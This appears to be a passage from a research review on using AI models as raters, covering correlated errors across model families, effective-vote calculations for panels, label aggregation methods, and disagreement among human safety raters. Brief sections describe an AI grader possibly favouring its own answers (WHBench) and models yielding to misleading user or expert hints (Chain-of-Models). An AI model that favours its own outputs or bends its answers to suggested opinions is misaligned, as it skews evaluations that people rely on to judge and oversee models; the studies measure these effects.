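The probes made fewer shared errors because they were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent than the models'. The probes also had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. A second rater's accuracy may therefore matter more than which developer made it. The models judged claims without first writing out their reasoning, so the figures may differ for raters that do.

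### A different kind of rater

If similar training and design cause shared errors, a rater that works differently might make different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 judgements about essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

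The sample for each decision model was its 12 most confident errors from each of seven data sets, 84 in all. Three language models judged these 84 items, giving 252 verdicts.

| | Verdicts repeating the error | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The expected share is how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same question and human label. This accounts for general habits such as strict marking, but not for unusually misleading items. The most confident errors probably include more of these items. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess over the expected share was smaller, at 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the data set.

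Many of these apparent errors may also be matters of opinion. Of the 72 confident Jev errors in data sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed, which leaves ten that disagreement can't explain.

The two kinds of rater are also more alike than they look. The Decider is a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label some examples. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three raters it was compared with, is from the same series as Sol. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data. Rao and Callison-Burch list shared training, overly literal reading, reluctance to give top marks, and rating conventions missing from the instructions as possible causes, but say their data can't distinguish between them.

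### When models agree more than people do

Where human raters disagree, the models may be right and the human labels unreliable. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports a pilot study in astronomy in which seven raters judged whether later papers had answered each of 90 research questions. The raters were five models, a professional annotation team and Mao, as a non-expert. They could label each question as answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed.

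| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Mao and the professional team | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Mao and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 |

The agreement of 0.71 between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo is partly an artefact, because both models hardly ever used the label "answered". Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all four labels, so their agreement of 0.60 is more informative. They agreed far more closely than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo did, even though GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo share a developer.

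The figure for people comes from a single pair, one of them a non-expert, so it may be a poor guide to how well two astronomers would agree. Mao blames the labels, which don't specify how much progress counts as an answer. If so, the two newer models may agree because they interpret a vague rule the same way, which wouldn't make their interpretation right.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test because its human raters resolved their disagreements. Two researchers labelled why a student had gone wrong in each of 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.588. They then discussed the 29 disputed cases and settled on final labels without seeing the models' answers. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed with each other at 0.755 to 0.781, but with the final labels at only 0.524 to 0.597.

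If there are two possible labels and raters' errors are independent, the correlation between two raters is the product of each one's correlation with the correct label. Kappa behaves similarly, so models that have a kappa of about 0.56 with the correct labels should have a kappa of roughly 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31 with each other. The actual figure is more than twice that, so either the models share many errors or the final human labels are often wrong where the models are right.

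The models tended to diagnose a gap in the student's understanding even where the researchers found too little evidence for any diagnosis. This suggests that the models share errors, but it isn't conclusive, because the final labels came from the same two people and could contain their shared mistakes. A third expert could check this by judging the disputed extracts without knowing where each label came from.

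When answers can be checked, agreement is some evidence that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, asking models each question 50 times. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Consistency was least useful as a signal for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident. The study measured how often each model agreed with itself, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement between models from different developers.

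## How many independent opinions a panel of AI raters contains

An evaluator who doesn't trust one rater can ask several and take the majority label. The mathematical argument for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied votes between two options in 1785. His theorem says that if every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

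If raters make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine 90.1%. Nine copies of one rater are still right only 70% of the time. If a type of case misleads most raters, so that each is right only 30% of the time, a majority of nine independent raters is right 9.9% of the time.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to AI raters by proposing to replace one large rater with a panel of smaller models from different developers. Kohli (2026) reports in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that such panels outperformed single large raters on six data sets. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so a panel may contain fewer independent opinions than it has members.

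### From error correlation to effective votes

Kohli, who works at Apple, estimated the number with a formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey sampling. For each rater, write down a 1 for every case it gets wrong and a 0 for every case it gets right. The correlation between two of these lists is the error correlation of that pair. After averaging over all pairs, the formula for k raters is:

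effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

Kohli's nine raters had a mean error correlation of 0.391 on the main data set, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes.

If each rater's error has variance v, the average of n independent raters has error variance v/n. If the errors of every pair of raters have correlation ρ, the average of k raters has error variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula, n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

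At a correlation of 0.391, three raters have 1.68 effective votes, five have 1.95, and a hundred would have 2.52. The limit is 1 / 0.391 = 2.56 effective votes, however many raters are added. Reducing the correlation helps much more than adding raters. At a correlation of 0.20, nine raters would have 3.5 effective votes.

### Nine models from seven families

The raters in Kohli's study were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For items from MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For items from AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each of these items, and their most common label served as the gold label. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of the three data sets and added 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers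 from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single rater | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The predictions come from a simulation. Kohli recorded how often each model confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. The simulation then drew each model's vote at random from those rates and took the majority. It accounts for items that people find hard, but not for items that only models find hard. Dividing the MNLI items into ten levels of difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap between 72% and 94%, up from 6.8% with three levels.

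All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items, but their label differed from the gold label on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli estimates that the rate would be about 0.02% if the raters were independent.

Choosing models from different families did little to make their errors more independent. The errors of the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and those of the two Meta models 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, those seven models were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Seven raters with the original average correlation would have been equivalent to 2.09, so the best models' errors were more alike than average.

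Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness setting had almost no effect. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### The best rater and the crowd's majority

The best single rater matched or beat the panel on every data set, but an evaluator has to choose a rater before knowing which one is best, as Kohli acknowledges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best rater on SNLI, but Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI. Someone who chose Claude because of its SNLI result would have got 68.3% on MNLI, less than the panel's 72.0%.

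The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a rater chosen at random. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average rater, so the two results don't conflict. Using a panel protects an evaluator from choosing a bad rater, even if the panel can't match the best one.

Another weakness is that an "error" on the three sentence data sets means only that a model disagreed with the most common label from a crowd of people. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement. On 28 of the 3,000 items, two labels tied for most common, and which one counted as correct depended arbitrarily on the software.

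All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, sometimes with different wrong labels. Of these, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label got half the crowd's votes. On average, 35.3% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Many of these errors may therefore come from models reading an ambiguous sentence the same way.

Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still amounted to only 2.67 independent votes, and they amounted to even fewer on RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a crowd's majority. The models are no longer the newest, but a newer panel wouldn't necessarily do better, since Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

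### What the human figures mean

Kohli also reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for simulated panels of ten people, about twice as many as for the models. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the crowd's distribution and treated them as ten people's votes. Nine people with the same error correlations would have 3.9 to 5.5 effective votes, which is the fairer comparison with nine models.

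The figures describe strangers picked at random from a crowd. Colleagues who had trained together on one set of rules might share more errors.

A panel can also gain effective votes without getting better, because careless mistakes are independent too. If two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair counts as 1.33 effective votes. Adding a third rater who picks labels at random lowers the mean correlation to 0.17 and raises the total to 2.25, although the new rater contributes no information. The formula works best for raters of similar accuracy.

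### Twenty-one raters that beat their best member

In *SynthAVE*, a study by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026), a larger panel did much better with almost as few effective votes. The raters read a product description and decided whether a claim about the product was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. If the text described a silver laptop stand without giving its weight, for example, "colour: silver" was correct, "colour: black" was incorrect, and any claim about the weight was impossible to determine.

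Seven models from different developers were each run with three prompts, making 21 raters. Their mean error correlation was 0.36, so they were equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6 independent raters. The mean correlation was 0.53 between raters that used the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between raters that used different models.

| Panel | Raters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
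| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

The full panel beat every member, the best of which reached 92.1%. Among panels of three raters, three different models did better than one model with three prompts.

However, the way the reference labels were produced favoured the panel. A program had written each description to fit an intended label. When the panel's majority matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label without review. On those products, the panel counts as right by definition, and any member that disagreed with the majority counts as wrong. An expert decided the labels for the other 1,416 products.

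An expert also checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. Weighted for how the researchers chose the sample, this result implies that about 270 of the 11,310 accepted labels are wrong. Correcting them would lower the panel's score by about 2.1 points. The best member would gain where it had rightly disagreed with the panel and lose where it had made the same mistake. To erase the panel's reported 3.1-point lead, the best member would have to be right on about three-quarters of the 270. The panel is probably better than every member, but by less than 3.1 points.

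Unanimous labels were more reliable here than in Kohli's study. The expert checked 100 of them and found no mistakes, though this is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. These labels had also passed an extra test by matching the program's target label.

The number of effective votes doesn't explain why one panel beat its best member and the other usually didn't. The formula accounts only for errors shared by pairs of raters, but the majority vote also depends on how many raters are wrong on the same case. Suppose three raters are each wrong on 10 of 100 cases with two possible labels, and each pair shares four errors. The error correlation is 0.33 and the panel has 1.8 effective votes, but these figures don't determine how many errors all three raters share.

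| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases all three get wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Cases exactly two get wrong | 0 | 12 |
| Cases exactly one gets wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Majority accuracy | 96% | 88% |

Panel A is more accurate than its members, which are each 90% accurate, while panel B is less accurate than any of them. To find out whether a panel helps, an evaluator therefore has to test the panel's combined labels as well as count its votes.

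### Can better weighting recover the lost votes?

A majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that weights raters by their apparent reliability without using gold labels. It starts from the majority labels and uses them to estimate how often each rater confuses one label with another. It then recalculates the labels, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

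Kohli compared this method with two that use gold labels to set the weights.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Weighting the raters by accuracy changed the results very little, partly because the raters were about equally accurate. Weighting them by error correlations improved results on three data sets but lowered them by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

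The standard methods fail with related raters because they count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time, safe and unsafe cases are equally common, and two of the raters are the same model. The two copies answer "safe" and the third rater answers "unsafe". A method that assumes independence puts the probability of "safe" at 80%, but each side has only one independent opinion, so the probability is 50%. Dawid-Skene can make this worse, because the copies always agree and therefore look reliable.

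Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, represent the dependence between raters directly. They use an Ising model, which comes from physics and has one term for each rater's tendency to choose a label and one for each pair's tendency to vote alike. If the pairs' tendencies are the same whichever of the two labels is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence. If they differ, the amount of agreement is also evidence about which label is correct.

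Suppose harmless requests split the panel, while each harmful one fools either nearly all the raters or almost none. Each rater alone might be no more accurate than a coin toss, and a method that assumes independence would then do no better however many raters it combined. But a nearly unanimous panel would indicate a harmful request, even if the raters agreed on "safe". Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such cases, the error rate of a method that models the dependence correctly falls towards zero as raters are added, while that of a method that assumes independence doesn't improve.

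This case is artificial, but it contradicts Kohli's broader conclusion that the method of combining votes can't overcome correlated errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report better results than the classical methods on relevance, toxicity and summary labels from ten models. The practical difficulty is the number of quantities to estimate. Ten raters form 45 pairs, so a model with a separate term for each pair under each of two labels needs 90 pair terms.

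### Averages that withstand a failed rater

Evaluators often average raters' scores, and one failed rater can distort the mean. Suppose three raters score an answer for accuracy and clarity. Two give (4, 4) and (4, 3), but the third returns unreadable text, which the program records as (0, 0). The mean is about (2.7, 2.3), well below both real ratings.

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) propose using the geometric median instead, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the raters' scores. In this example it is (4, 3). Such failures happen in practice. The smallest of their models produced unreadable output on 33% of samples in one multilingual test, although the average across 13 models was only 3.4%.

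Most of the evidence for the geometric median comes from faults the researchers added themselves. When they replaced 30% of the scores on one data set with random extremes, the geometric median of three raters had a typical error of 1.18 points, compared with about 1.45 for the mean. Without added faults, the median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the mean's. The median also can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares, because it moves towards the majority. Since a program can detect unreadable output and ask the rater again, the method is most useful against bad scores that look normal.

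The raters' scores in the study had an average correlation of 0.71 on the UltraFeedback data set and 0.49 on two others, HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3. The calculation compares the raters' scores only with each other, so UltraFeedback's reference labels can't explain its higher figure, although Acharya and colleagues attribute it to those labels, which came from GPT-4.

Two competent raters' scores can be correlated even when their errors are independent, because both will score good answers higher than bad ones. If the variance in true quality is twice the variance of each rater's errors, their scores will have a correlation of 0.67. UltraFeedback's answers may simply differ more in quality. For the same reason, the 0.71 used to calculate the ceiling of 1.4 effective votes doesn't belong in that formula, which needs the correlation between errors.

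They also recorded whether each rater's scores fell within a set distance of the reference labels, and correlated those results between raters. This correlation is closer to an error correlation, and it was 0.45 to 0.53 on both UltraFeedback and HelpSteer 2. At those values, a panel of three raters has about 1.5 effective votes.

### Different verdicts, similar rankings

Raters can disagree about many answers and still rank the tested models alike, as with the relevance labels at TREC. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 questions about women's health, with three runs per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers against 23 criteria and reference answers from clinicians, and GPT-5.4 graded them again.

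The two raters agreed on whether an answer was correct, partially correct or incorrect only 51.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.238. But the correlation between their rankings of the 22 models was 0.916, where 1 means the same order. Each score averages about 141 answers, and the scores ranged from 35.2% to 72.1%, so most disagreements had little effect on the order.

The high correlation is only weak evidence that the rankings agree on closely matched models. With 22 models, a correlation of 0.916 means that a model's place typically differs by two or three between the rankings. If the rankings were identical except that the first and third models were swapped, the correlation would still be above 0.99.

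This matters because the main rater was a Claude model and Claude models came first and second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own answers and scored 67.1%, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 66.8%, so a very small self-preference could have decided second place. Hiding the models' names from the rater doesn't rule this out, because a rater can favour its own answers without recognising them. Two older Claude models came 14th and 15th, so any preference for Claude models wasn't strong enough to put all of them near the top. Maurya and colleagues could address the question by publishing the ranking based on GPT-5.4's ratings next to the one based on Claude's.

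### Asking another family to check

A model from another family can review the first rater's work instead of voting. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B answer exam questions that included a misleading hint, such as a claim that most people or leading experts chose a certain option. An auditor then read Qwen's reasoning and gave a final answer. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions for each type of hint.

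| | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen, then GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen, then GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen, then Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 87.5% | 82.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |

The best auditor depended on the type of hint, and a model that resisted hints well on its own could be a poor auditor. Kimi's result on majority opinion is especially odd because it scored below the 83% it would have got by always accepting Qwen's answer. It must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. Wang and colleagues say that correcting another model's reasoning is a different skill from resisting a hint, but that doesn't explain a score this low. A technical problem, such as unreadable output, is possible.

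Choosing the auditor to suit the type of hint raised average accuracy to 88.4% on held-out questions, compared with 80.5% for Qwen alone. Kimi alone averaged 88.6% on the full set of questions, so an evaluator who can change the first rater might do as well with one good model as with an audit. The study gives no confidence intervals, and it doesn't test a same-family auditor on the same first rater, so it can't show that an auditor is effective because it comes from a different family.

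An auditor that reads the first rater's reasoning also isn't an independent vote, since that reasoning can influence it. This problem doesn't arise when the raters label each case separately and another rater is added only when they disagree. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in a test of how AI agents behave in a team. One teammate follows a script, and its next line depends on whether the tested agent complies, challenges it or hedges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 label the agent's message, and GPT-5 settles their disagreements.

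The two Claude models agreed on 81% of messages, so GPT-5 was needed for only about a fifth of them. Skipping GPT-5 when the Claude models agree saves money without changing the outcome, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. But for the same reason, GPT-5 can't correct a mistake the Claude models share.

To check for such mistakes, Wu and colleagues had two people label 20 messages each without seeing the models' labels. The people agreed with the AI raters on 33 of the 40 messages (82.5%). Raters from four other model families agreed with the people about as often, and the researchers found no sign that the Claude raters favoured Claude agents. But with only 40 messages, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%, so the comparison with people could easily miss a moderate difference between the Claude raters and the others. The risk to the scores was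 limited in any case, because a program checks the final result of each task and the AI raters only steer the scripted teammate.

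## What disagreement among human raters shows about safety

Studies of AI panels usually count a label as wrong when it differs from the most common human label. This makes sense if the raters in the minority made mistakes. But if they disagree with the majority about what is harmful, the most common label only shows which view more raters held.

### Two readings of a split vote

Raters may disagree because some make mistakes when they are tired or in a hurry, even though all of them are trying to measure the same thing. If so, adding raters brings the majority closer to the right label, as in Condorcet's theorem. But raters may also disagree because their experiences or beliefs give them different standards, in which case a larger pool only gives a more exact picture of the standards its members hold.

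Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about an immigrant's accent. Everyone in group B finds it harmful, as does a quarter of group A.

| Rater pool | Flags from A | Flags from B | Total | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from A, 4 from B | 4 | 4 | 8 of 20 | Safe |
| 12 from A, 8 from B | 3 | 8 | 11 of 20 | Unsafe |

In the first pool, the majority vote overrides a judgement that everyone in group B shares. The label changes once group B makes up more than a third of the pool, even though no rater's judgement has changed.

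Chance also affects the result, because most labelling projects use only three to five raters per item, as Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset*. Five people drawn at random from a large population with the first mix would call the joke unsafe about 32% of the time.

The vote would still be 8 to 12 if 40% of each group had flagged the joke. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need many ratings per item and some information about the raters. If the disagreement is only random error, grouping raters by background should explain it no better than grouping them at random.

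Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned this idea into a measure, the group association index. It divides the agreement within a group by the agreement between its members and everyone else, so a value of 1 means the grouping makes no difference. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, they shuffle the raters' demographic details many times and count how often a random group scores at least as high.

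### DICES: over 100 ratings for each conversation

The DICES data contain conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the set that Aroyo and colleagues analyse, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The recruiters aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States.

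Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about each one, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made a rating "unsafe", and 33% of ratings were unsafe by this rule. The rule magnifies the effect of careless answers, since a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to a random 2.5% of the questions would label a third of harmless conversations unsafe.

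The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their published counts imply that they dropped 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a companion analysis, lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one of the warning signs, although someone then checked each case by hand. A filter like this can remove raters who sincerely hold a minority view along with careless ones.

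The companion analysis combined both sets, with about 101,000 ratings that 252 people gave to whole conversations. Differences between conversations and stable differences between individual raters explained about 59% of the variation. Adding ethnicity, gender, age and education raised this only to about 60%. Background may still matter, because the model without demographics already included a personal level of strictness for each rater, which absorbs any steady difference between groups. The remaining variation, roughly 40%, could be error or people reacting differently to particular topics.

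Neither ethnicity nor gender alone made much difference to how raters judged safety, but some combinations of the two did. Among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety risks than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more. An average over all women would hide this because the differences partly cancel out. However, the Asian group had only 24 raters, so a few people could strongly affect its result.

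### DIVE: harmful images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected similar data for AI-generated images. Their DIVE data set has 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them. The 637 raters were split almost evenly among 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

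The table shows how likely a person from the first group was to give a higher score than a person from the second, where 50% means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| GenZ and GenX raters | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are statistically significant but small, so a rater's group is a poor guide to what that person will find harmful. The gaps narrow when people judge harm to others, perhaps because many raters know that others see things differently.

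Narrower groups were sometimes more cohesive. The group association index was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for Black GenZ raters. Krippendorff's alpha across all raters was only 0.24. If Black GenZ raters agreed with outsiders at about that level, their agreement with each other would be about 0.33, so even this group was far from unanimous.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated ordinary evaluations with five ratings per image. Among the 450 images tagged as biased, Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, as groups, would each flag 24 to 28 images that everyone else would pass. That is about 6% of the images, enough to matter for a benchmark.

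Some of the differences between ethnic groups may be due to chance. Each image had about 32 ratings split among five groups, so the simulation drew each group's five ratings from only about six. One unusually strict rater could therefore affect most of the 100 repetitions. Running the simulation on randomly formed groups would show how many images would produce such differences by chance alone.

The researchers also preferred images that earlier raters had disagreed on. This makes differences easier to study, but disagreement is probably higher than it would be for ordinary images.

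### What a score of 3 means to different groups

Groups can also differ in how they use a scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, first released March 2025) examined this by testing whether a higher score from a group means that an image is more likely to be unsafe, and how well the group's scores separate unsafe images from safe ones. The study used the DIVE ratings, so it isn't independent evidence that the groups differ.

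Both tests need a reference for what is unsafe. The researchers used two: the verdicts of trained raters following written guidelines, and the scores of all the other crowd raters.

In this invented example, each percentage covers the images that a group gave a particular score, and shows what share of them the trained raters judged unsafe.

| Score given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Ordering measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
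| Group X | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Group Y | 5% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 0.50 |

The ordering measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the likelihood of an image breaking the guidelines rises steadily with its score. An image that group Y scores 3 is no more likely to break the guidelines than one it scores 1. Averaging the two groups' scores would hide this.

Measured against the trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores, but they separated unsafe from safe images about as well as other groups. Measured against the rest of the crowd, Black groups scored lowest on both tests. The differences were significant at the 5% level, with margins of error of at most 0.01.

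A group may score low because it sees harms that the reference ratings don't reflect, so a low score doesn't make its members bad raters. Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Groups for whom religion was important, and groups of LGBTQ+ raters, had lower ordering scores when the rest of the crowd was the reference.

### Can a model answer as someone else?

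Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so Rastogi and colleagues tested whether an AI rater could imitate the DIVE groups. They gave a version of Google's Gemma with 4 billion parameters the same instructions as the human raters and told it which group to represent. The rank correlation between its scores and the group's, measured with Kendall's tau, averaged 0.23, compared with 0.024 when the model had no demographic information. Ignoring ties, the model put about 61 or 62 of every 100 pairs of images in the same order as the group did, compared with 51 without the demographic information.

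The improvement may have little to do with the groups. The model's original scores were almost unrelated to people's (a correlation of 0.024), and the persona raised the correlation to between 0.21 and 0.26 for every gender, generation and ethnic group. The same rise would appear if the longer prompt simply got the model to do the task properly. A stronger test would check whether scores from a "Black woman" persona match Black women's scores better than White men's.

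Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested how 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rate politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of a group's ratings, because groups with the same average can still rate differently. In one example, four men and four women gave a Reddit comment the same average offensiveness score. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale, while two of the women chose the lowest and one the highest.

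Without a persona, every model matched college-educated raters best, and nearly all matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The next table shows the offensiveness results when the researchers added a persona to instruction-tuned models, the kind most evaluators use. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Group's real difference from the average rating | Change caused by the persona |
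|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters and showed one for women that was absent from the human ratings. The match with Black raters got worse by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's ratings one step further from those of the real group. An exaggerated change could have improved the match if the model's ratings had started too low. Larger models matched people better overall, but personas helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

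Personas did bring base models closer to nearly every group, which suggests that instruction tuning causes the problem. Each text had only six human ratings on average, so a group's ratings of one text often came from one or two people. The researchers checked their results with a measure that is less sensitive to small numbers of raters.

Adding detail to the persona doesn't reliably improve a model's agreement with human raters. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of up to nine attributes on five small models. On toxicity, the Mistral model's agreement with human raters (kappa) rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ+, but listing all eight attributes was not the best choice for any model. On politeness, adding the rater's race lowered a Llama model's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

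*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models, including stronger ones, on 20 data sets of human answers. A score of 100 means a model predicted the spread of answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than assuming every answer was equally common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. Asking the leading models to represent a specific group lowered their scores by an average of 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. Instruction tuning improved scores on questions where people mostly agreed but lowered them where people were most divided.

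The group results in *SimBench* come from opinion surveys, not safety labels, and none of these persona tests used the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but evaluators would have to compare their answers with those of real members of each group to find out.

In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) gave three AI raters prompts with demographic details and treated small changes in the ratings as a sign of robustness. But if the demographic groups disagree, a rater that ignores these details is wrong about at least one group. Their pipeline included no new human ratings that could reveal this error.

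### Estimating a group's average view

AI raters do better when the task is to estimate an average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, then compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of that group. For women, one AI estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

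An AI estimate can be as accurate as the average of four human raters and still be far off. Suppose 40% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as either 0% or 100%, which is far from 40%, and the average of four answers is typically off by about 24 percentage points. An AI estimate with that typical error would be equally good. Such an estimate is useful to an evaluator who can afford only a few raters, but a large sample of the group would be much more accurate.

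On the DICES conversations, the error in GPT-OSS 120B's estimates also grew as the groups became more specific, and it was generally larger for less common ethnic groups. These are the groups for which evaluators most need estimates. People were better than most models at estimating how the views of men and non-binary people differed on particular comments.

The same arithmetic can make AI raters look better than people. A model that always predicts the average rating will be closer to that average than most individual raters are, even if it can't represent any of their views. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested AI raters on descriptions of software, warns that when people disagree, comparing AI raters with pooled human labels often makes the AI raters appear to match or surpass people.

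### Three kinds of diversity

A "diverse panel" can mean models from different families, one model with several personas, or different people. Each can correct a different problem.

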